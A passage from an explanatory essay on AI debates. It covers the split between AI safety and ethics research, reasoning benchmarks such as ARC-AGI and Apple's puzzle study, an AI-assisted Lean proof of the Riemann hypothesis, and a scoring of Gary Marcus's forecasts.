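Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 58% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. They concluded that contact between the communities depends on a few people and would collapse without them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any research field have very many co-authors.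 Removing the 100 best-connected authors also had much the same effect with shuffled labels as with real ones. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs from opposite communities were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

### Whether AI ethics lost ground after 2023

Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) has the best figures on the common complaint that AI safety has displaced AI ethics. The study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Its share rose most sharply after the open letters, from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, while its yearly output rose from 318 papers to 1,213.

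AI ethics therefore lost its lead but kept its share of a field that nearly tripled in size, although its share at the general machine learning and language conferences had slipped to 4.2% by 2025. That growth is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the distraction charge, at least for published research. The figures cannot show whether ethics would have grown faster without the competition.

Most of the growth was also outside research on catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters of the conference safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside models), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the control of untrusted models, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much work on those subjects appears in company reports and online papers, which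 Silva and Oduro did not count.

Silva and Oduro focus mainly on who gets left out. Only 8 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this result partly follows from the study's definitions, which assigned most work on social bias to ethics. But some of the omitted harm comes from safety measures. Several papers published as ethics research found that toxicity filters or alignment training disadvantaged speakers of African American English.

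### Explanations for the division

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) suggest that one root of the conflict is disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. The safety side generally thinks that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while the ethics side considers the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects other judgments, such as how urgent the problem seems and whether a person who warns of extinction appears sincere. Safety researchers complain that critics dismiss language models as mere imitators, or "spicy autocorrect", without asking whether such models could become the basis of autonomous agents.

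Disagreement about capability explains the public arguments well, but it doesn't explain why the safety and ethics communities are so separate in their ordinary work. AI ethics has long been interested in transparency, which overlaps with interpretability, and a researcher can study either without a view on rogue AI. Yet only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study appeared at the three conferences devoted to ethics. Some researchers may choose interpretability because they fear losing control of AI, so beliefs about capability could still contribute indirectly to the separation.

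Differences in training and methods probably explain more of this everyday separation. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and only 1% studied people. Ethics papers were about ten times as likely to study people and six times as likely to use evidence from systems already in use. Bristow and colleagues trace the ethics community to research on algorithmic bias and to the social study of science, and the safety community to control theory and a movement concerned with existential risk. People with such different training would often publish in different places even if they agreed about what AI will be able to do.

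The two sides also disagree about values, which better evidence about AI would not settle. Bristow and colleagues describe safety researchers as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and ethics researchers as giving priority to those who are already worst off. Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that being replaced by more intelligent machines was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro answer that what counts as a catastrophe depends on whose suffering researchers notice.

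Some critics say that affluent white men are drawn to the issue of existential risk because present harms seldom reach them. The metasurvey counts against a simple version of this explanation, because 53% of respondents from under-represented minorities found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents. This doesn't show that the minority respondents would make preventing one their first priority. Michael and colleagues suggest that their answers may reflect AI's record of disproportionately harming these groups, in which case present harms would be a reason they expect worse.

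Resentment over money and treatment adds to the hostility. Ethics researchers believe that safety researchers are better organized and funded, which some safety researchers dispute. Ethics researchers also remember colleagues who lost their jobs for raising concerns at companies that later embraced the language of safety. Gebru and Mitchell say this happened to them at Google. Safety researchers remember critics calling their work a fetish or a pseudo-religion. Nobody has measured how much of the separation between the two groups these grievances cause.

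No study measures how much each cause contributes to the split. Disagreement about future capability is probably the main reason leading figures dismiss each other's priorities, while differences in methods and venues probably do more to separate ordinary researchers. Disagreement about whether models understand language seems to matter less than either, since believing that they do predicted concern about catastrophe so poorly.

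### Attempts at reconciliation

Michael and colleagues hoped the metasurvey would show researchers how divided the field was, so that they would stop taking their own views for granted. There is little sign that it worked. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the field was already in crisis and the survey "just gave us a stronger sense".

Bristow and colleagues argue that there are more than two camps. They point out that both communities want stronger regulation, doubt that technology companies will behave responsibly and worry that today's design flaws will be hard to reverse later. They also value "surprising validators", people whose mix of views doesn't fit the usual divisions and who can help each group understand the other.

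Roytburg and Miller make more practical proposals. They recommend using interpretability methods to audit systems for bias, and they suggest that researchers who want AI to follow human values borrow ways of consulting the public from AI ethics. They also want shared benchmarks that require a model to resist misuse and treat groups fairly at the same time. The research on African American English shows why this could help. A toxicity filter that blocks more abuse by also blocking harmless dialect would seem better on a test of safety alone, but a shared benchmark would also show that the filter treats the dialect's speakers unfairly.

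They also want joint conferences and praise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI for bringing the two subjects together, but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. According to Silva and Oduro, the share of ethics papers at general conferences rose from about 60% in 2020–22 to 68% in 2023–25. The communities therefore have more chances to meet, though this doesn't mean they are working together.

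The clearest cooperation has been on reports for governments. Roytburg and Miller criticize the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 for largely neglecting bias. This seems unfair, because the report, led by Yoshua Bengio, has sections on both bias and loss of control. Its many contributors included Julian Michael; Emma Strubell, whose energy estimates were used in "Stochastic Parrots"; and Deborah Raji, who had written with Bender and Hanna about the limits of benchmarks.

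Companies have mostly kept the subjects apart. Developers use safety frameworks to state when they will restrict a model, and Silva and Oduro found that most of these frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. The two exceptions are Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and NVIDIA's, which sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee.

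## Two tests meant to separate reasoning from imitation

A model's right answer to a familiar question is weak evidence of reasoning, because the question may have been in its training data. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a test meant to remove this doubt. Researchers at Apple tried a different approach in June 2025. Commentators cited poor results on both tests as evidence that AI models only imitate.

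### A puzzle that nobody can prepare for

Chollet thought that intelligence should mean efficiency at learning new skills, not skill at any one task. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually three, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts at drawing what the rule makes of it. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but an invented one with three of each shows the idea:

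1. In the first pair, the input is black except for a red cell in the top left corner. In the output, the whole top row is red. Perhaps a coloured cell fills its row.
2. In the second pair, the input has a green cell in the centre, and in the output the middle column is green. So red fills rows and green fills columns.
3. In the third pair, there is a red cell at the left end of the middle row and a green one in the top right corner. The output has a red middle row and a green right column, and the cell where they cross is green. So green covers red.
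4. The test grid has a red cell in the top right corner and a green one in the bottom left. The answer is a green left column, with the other two cells of the top row red.

Solving these puzzles takes no knowledge beyond simple ideas about shapes and objects, which children normally have before they are four. Memorization should not help much, because people wrote each puzzle by hand with its own rule, two or three examples are too few for statistical learning, and the organizers keep the puzzles used for official scoring private.

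The design was weaker than it looked. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, acknowledges that a brute-force search through simple grid operations could have scored 49% as early as 2020. Chollet and his colleagues also describe CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from random values, trains only on the examples in the current puzzle and solves 20% of the original test. It was trained on no text, so it can't be imitating people, but it isn't a general reasoner either. A middling ARC score therefore proves little, while a very low one is more informative because it means the system fails at something most people find easy.

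### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop now run the test through the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules, so people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score depends on the number of moves, and to reach 100%, a system must finish every level in no more moves than the human baseline.

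The table lists the main results. They come from slightly different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean nothing.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | Hand-written search program |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | Competition limits on computing |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 87.5% | Trained on public ARC puzzles, huge computing budget |
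| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | Standard |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | o3 | 3% | Standard |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | Competition limits on computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | Standard |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Adapted: added software revises answers |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | Reported by ARC Prize |
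| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best public model | 0.5% | Standard |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Adapted: keeps its reasoning between moves |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Adapted: keeps its reasoning between moves |

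The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra on the games are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's 95.8% in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Faisal also reports the results of this year's competition, which the foundation released on December 4. The winning entry scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

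The two setups for ARC-AGI-3 differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. A person playing the game remembers their own thoughts, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same software. In that setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 80%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

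Zeng, Wang and colleagues got an even larger effect by changing only the software. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they told models to work like physicists by writing the game's rules as a program, checking the program against what happened, and using it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. Anybody could study these games in advance, and people had supplied the method. The team also reported the result itself, after replaying low-scoring games with more computing and keeping the better score. Even so, the model evidently had abilities that the ordinary test hadn't brought out. Risk assessments should therefore consider that a limit measured on a model alone may disappear when somebody adds software.

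Memorization has also returned in a subtler form. ARC files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The foundation's prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think contained neither this code nor the name of the test, yet the model's written reasoning used the right colours, which strongly suggests it had been trained on ARC data. That data wouldn't have included the private puzzles, but a company can have a model invent and solve millions of similar ones until little in the private set is new. High scores on the first two versions are therefore weaker evidence of adaptation than they would have been in 2019. Memorization explains less about high scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose designers required every game to differ from the others and from existing video games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on that test's public leaderboard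 for a system built on an open model, with no internet access and no training on the test games. The system's agents tested guesses in short bursts of moves and kept files of the rules they had confirmed or ruled out.

### How Chollet changed his mind

In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He also said OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, partly by drawing everybody's attention to language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) later repeated that remark. In early December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* still described the test as undefeated "by a considerable margin".

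OpenAI announced o3's score about two weeks later. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models never could, and that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI and predicted that it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, where it went on to score 3%. By August 2025 he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to five.

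Chollet was partly right when he said that training ever larger models on ever more text would not solve ARC. The foundation reports that models without a reasoning stage still do poorly even on the first version. He seems to have misjudged how soon companies would get past this by teaching language models to reason at length. In January 2026 he and his colleagues were still arguing that AI could reason only in areas where it already had plenty of knowledge, and placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations "firmly within the realm of science fiction". That now looks overconfident, since by September a model was beating the median human player's efficiency on 96% of levels in games it had never seen. But winning a small game is far from producing a major innovation, so ARC-AGI-3 alone doesn't refute their statement.

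### Apple's four puzzles

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple called their paper "The Illusion of Thinking". They wanted puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time while keeping the rules the same, and they used simulators to check every move. They chose four:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
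- **Checker Jumping:** make red and blue checkers on a line change places by sliding or jumping into the one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with somebody else's agent unless their own is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

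The researchers compared models that reason at length with closely related models that answer directly. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used far fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with five discs and failed with ten.

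Other findings seemed to be stronger evidence against real reasoning. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models collapsed, the models began to use fewer tokens for thinking, although they had plenty left. When the researchers put the complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. Claude could also solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but not the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suspected that it had seen few river puzzles of that size in training. If so, its success depended more on familiarity than on the number of steps, as we would expect if it were imitating.

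### Output limits and impossible crossings

Critics replied that the models had failed at typing, not at reasoning. To move N discs, one has to move the N − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2^N − 1. The Apple team asked for every move to be written out and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. At a rough ten tokens per move, the answers alone would have these lengths:

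| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | Barely, with little room to think |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 | No |

So no model could have passed with 15 discs, and a zero there is not evidence about its reasoning. Some models wrote that they would stop because the list was getting too long. The river puzzle had a worse fault. The team used a boat for three in the larger versions, but with that boat there is no solution for six or more pairs, and the models got a zero for not finding one.

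The best-known rebuttal, "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", named Claude Opus as its first author. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, though its point about impossible crossings was correct. The paper also reported that models could easily write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Writing that program is a poor substitute for the original test because it is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could recall it.

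The Apple paper's results counter part of the criticism. Accuracy had already collapsed at ten discs, where the answer fits comfortably within the output limit, and Claude failed the river puzzle at three pairs, which is solvable. Gary Marcus, who had headlined his response to the paper "A knockout blow for LLMs?", agreed that the authors should have dealt with output limits. But he pointed out that models were failing with eight discs, which takes only 255 moves.

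The collapse may still be less dramatic than it looks. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of a flawless answer is about 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and practically zero for 15. A small, steady error rate can therefore produce a sudden drop even if the model never stops reasoning. The failure is still some evidence against the models' reasoning, because a careful reasoner would check its work, and they had enough tokens to do so.

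Later experiments partly supported both sides. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in July 2025. They found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs when they could give the answer in stages, so output limits were not the whole explanation. But when the river puzzles were limited to solvable versions, a model solved some with more than 100 pairs. In September, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts for a simple task, so the models only had to carry it out. They concluded that failures on long tasks come largely from execution errors, and found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go. Two months later, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a small, cheap model, called it separately for each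 move, and chose the move by a vote among several copies.

That last result is about the whole system, not the model alone, and people had supplied the strategy. But people will use the whole system. The models of early 2025 were bad at following long procedures, which would have been a real obstacle to an AI trying to carry out a long plan by itself, though this weakness was a poor reason to expect the obstacle to last.

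*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) offers a philosophical reply to Apple's title. Kempt and Lavie accept that reasoning models imitate the way people think out loud, and that they lack grounding and make brittle mistakes as a result. But they argue that such imitation is a form of reasoning, because a model that writes down steps, tests them and corrects itself gains information from its own text, which a parrot doesn't. Like Gyges, they think the "stochastic parrot" metaphor now does harm. Their reason is that it may leave people more vulnerable to these systems and less interested in regulating them.

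### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that nobody had moved any closer to solving the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Neither Chollet's test nor Apple's included a problem of this kind.

The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x had a 1 in ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. There are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which is 1,000 when we count to a million.

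Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists what the Lean community had to establish before certifying it the next day: that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. This is better evidence against memorization than any private set of puzzles, because nobody had the answer to leak. Fluent wording couldn't have fooled the checker. But this is a single success, achieved with expert help, so it is weak evidence of how reliable Claude is on ordinary tasks.

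The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded with an ironic title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The evening before, he had told someone at dinner not to be sure that such a proof was years away. After readers complained that he had insulted the models, he added a note explaining the irony. The joke works against anyone who used "stochastic parrots" to mean that language models will never do much. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that a model's words have no grounded meaning, which a proof checker cannot test. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the code and explain them.

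Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people had misread it, and *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) gives three reasons. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. The work also depended on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and few other fields have anything similar. Finally, Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which he saw as a feat of brute force that led to little else.

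Alpöge's account partly supports the point about guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had the two of them work on combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that he found the right situation in which to apply them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me". He credits Claude with a crucial choice in the construction that he expected to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Claude therefore did more than carry out an expert's plan. Torres also cites *Quanta Magazine*'s comparison with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Guidance was important to this proof, but AI systems have found other new mathematics with very little of it.

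Marcus has a stronger point about checking. Lean can check whether a proof is right, but a person or a system has to find the proof first, so it's a mistake to treat Lean as the part that solved the problem. Lean does provide a reliable signal of success, which most work in medicine or business lacks. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that AI would improve most where such signals exist, so he didn't invent this explanation to save his position, though his wider record as a forecaster is mixed. The explanation offers limited comfort, because some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, are also easy to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the methods should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

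The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest of the three because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers email. Marcus cited the proof's length of 250,000 pages as a sign that it was inelegant. Alpöge later called that number a joke and put the true length at about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The original 17 million lines of code were also mostly padding. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used computer checks to confirm a 76,000-line version that followed on November 25.

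Marcus is skeptical about AGI but still worries about risk. After GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed its use of explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years, but denied that the score proved AGI. He also wrote "I doubt the world is ready" and complained that outsiders knew too little about how the system works to foresee its dangers.

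### When it is fair to change the test

Less than a week after the proof, a fellow researcher told Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who warns about AI catastrophe, that AI cannot be creative because it has never *posed* a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts. He also objects that no AI could have met the new standard yet, however creative, because a mathematical question takes many years to become famous and AI has been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year.

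The second criticism is stronger than the first. To show that someone has moved the goalposts, one has to know what standard that person set before, and Häggström doesn't say whether his colleague had ever promised to be impressed by a proof. If one skeptic said that AI would never prove a great theorem and another now says that it will never pose a great question, neither has necessarily changed their mind. The colleague's idea could also be made into a reasonable test by having mathematicians rate new questions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

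Changing a test is often good science. The Apple team's river puzzle needed changing because some versions had no solution, which would have been a flaw even if the models had done well. ARC needed changing because brute force could solve many of its puzzles, as the organizers admitted before o3 succeeded. A revision is fair if the reason for it would be good regardless of the scores, and if the people making it accept what the old test showed. Chollet acknowledged that o3 could do something new, shortened his timeline, and made a falsifiable prediction about the next version of ARC. Revision becomes evasion when people change the test without ever changing their belief, or won't say what result would count against that belief.

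Enthusiasts can be evasive too. Someone who responds to a model's failure at the Tower of Hanoi by saying that it can write a program to solve the puzzle is answering an easier question. Quoting the 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without mentioning the 70.3% is also evasive.

The ARC Prize Foundation describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as "definitionally a moving target", which could justify adding tests forever. But Chollet set a limit in December 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. According to Faisal, the foundation wants to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and aim it at the invention of new ideas. If untrained people can pass it and the best models can't, there will still be a gap of the kind ARC was designed to measure, but if most people fail it too, the foundation will have given up its original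 standard.

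## Skeptics' forecasts scored against outcomes and against other forecasters

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, mocked AI's founders in his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Two of them, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus pointed out that no program could yet play even good amateur chess and that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one. He thought strong players notice where the promising moves are before they calculate anything, and he doubted that a program following rules could do the same. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, to the delight of AI researchers. He replied that he had only described the programs of 1965. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Dreyfus became a famous example of a skeptic proved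 wrong, but the people he criticized had made the larger error. Today's skeptics should also be judged against rival forecasters.

### Gary Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, who called LaMDA "a spreadsheet for words", has probably made more checkable forecasts than any other capability skeptic. The best known is the title of his March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, and all of today's language models are built this way. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that language models improved at predicting text in a regular pattern, described by "scaling laws", as they grew and learned from more data. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. He also argued that the scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that larger models were already improving less on truthfulness,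 reasoning and common sense.

Marcus took his examples from the models of the time. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described a thirsty person who had poured a little grape juice into some cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus quoted the "stochastic parrots" phrase with approval. He recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A purely symbolic program had just beaten the best neural networks at NetHack, a dungeon game that creates a new map each time.

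"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was more cautious than its title, claiming only that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". Even so, the timing was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better at reasoning and common sense, largely because OpenAI had scaled up the same approach. By late 2024, people inside AI companies were reporting smaller gains from bigger base models, and developers turned to reinforcement learning. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. Nothing has refuted that narrower claim. But deep learning itself did not hit a wall, since reinforcement learning trains the same kind of neural network.

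Marcus has a better case on hybrid systems. Leading systems now write programs, run them and check proofs with other software, which all involve symbols and rules. According to a summary by PulseAugur, he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance since the language model because it was partly symbolic. But a neural network still decides which code to write, so his opponents can claim the same success.

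### The tasks Marcus bet on

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He listed five tasks, and Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them in 2029. Other people raised the stake to $500,000 within days (Marcus, 2022, in *Fortune*), but Musk never took the bet.

Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Gary Marcus on December 30, 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage) gives the terms. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even, so he was very confident.

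Four tasks appear in both lists. No judges have ruled on any of them, so the last column of the table gives an informal assessment as of December 2026.

| Task | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | 2027 and 2029 | Models that take video can do much of this, but nobody has tested it on the bet's terms |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text | 2027 and 2029 | Probably met |
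| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | 2027 and 2029 | Models write much longer programs, but "bug-free" is a strict standard |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | 2027 and 2029 | Probably met, or close |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | 2029 only | Not met |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 2027 only | Met for small games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 |
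| Write obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | 2027 only | Open, because models still invent facts |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2027 only | Open, for the same reason |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays (two tasks) | 2027 only | No sign of either |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | 2027 only | Arguable, since an expert guided the Riemann proof |

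Three of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet require prize-winning work, so even if AI does the other seven, Brundage will still need a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel to win. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks in Marcus's original bet before 2030, so they expected him to lose that bet, which Musk had ignored.

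The proof task shows how quickly such a list can become outdated. In 2022, Marcus placed it last of five tasks ordered from easiest to hardest for people. Around the turn of 2026, the computer scientist Josef Urban had language models produce about 130,000 lines of checked topology from a textbook in two weeks, on a subscription costing about $100. The judges may count the task as done if a system converts 20 papers out of 20, provided the papers build on mathematics already in a formal library. The cooking task, which most adults could manage, will probably be the last of the original five that AI completes.

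### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

At the start of 2025, Marcus made 25 predictions. He rated 17 as high confidence, six as medium and two as low. One of the 17 covered three short forecasts that he had posted an hour before OpenAI announced its o3 model. The table compares the other 24 with what had happened by the end of the year.

| Confidence | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
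| High | No AGI | Held |
| High | No system does more than four of the Brundage tasks | Probably held |
| High | Unreliability, hallucinations (invented facts) and reasoning errors persist (three predictions) | Held |
| High | Agents stay unreliable outside narrow uses | Mostly held, with programming as the main exception |
| High | Little or no profit from AI models, as opposed to chips | Held |
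| High | Humanoid robots stay limited; driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities (two) | Held |
| High | AI replaces few radiologists and less than 10% of the workforce (two) | Held |
| High | Little US consumer protection, with other countries looking to Europe; safety institutes lack legal power (two) | Mostly held, though Europe proposed delaying parts of its own AI law |
| High | Copyright suits continue; power use rises with little disclosure (two) | Held |
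| High | OpenAI shows products long before releasing them | Mixed: o3 took four months, but GPT-5 came out the day OpenAI announced it |
| Medium | Rival models converge, and some European ones catch up | Half right: the leading models converged, but Europe's lagged |
| Medium | Few customers adopt o3, because of its price and reliability | Doubtful: OpenAI cut the price by 80% in June |
| Medium | Companies stay tentative about large deployments | Disputed |
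| Medium | Valuations of AI companies may start to fall | Failed: OpenAI's reached $500 billion, more than triple the figure of a year before |
| Medium | Sora, OpenAI's video model, still gets physics wrong | Held |
| Medium | Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Too vague to score |
| Low | A large cyberattack in which AI plays an important part | Roughly right: Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations |
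| Low | No leap worthy of the name GPT-5 | Disputed: GPT-5 arrived in August and disappointed many users |

At the end of the year, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. His count seems about right, but in most of them he predicted that a known problem would continue for another twelve months. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI and predicted no change on every question would have scored almost as well. Marcus's record was mixed on the bolder predictions, where "no change" was not the obvious answer.

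Marcus still did much better than some of the optimists he was answering. OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the release of GPT-5, and *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that the backlash was validating what Marcus had said for years.

Marcus predicted that in 2026 AGI would not arrive, home robots would be mostly demonstrations, and a backlash against AI would grow. He also expected 2025 to turn out to be the peak of a financial bubble. He did not expect to score as well as before, because researchers had become more open to new ideas.

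### Who keeps the score

Scoring such predictions requires many judgments, and two people can score Marcus's seven forecasts for 2024 very differently. He predicted seven to ten models at GPT-4's level; no massive advance (with no GPT-5, or a disappointing one); price wars; little lasting advantage for any company; no robust solution to hallucinations; modest lasting corporate adoption; and modest profits split among seven to ten firms. He considered all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3.

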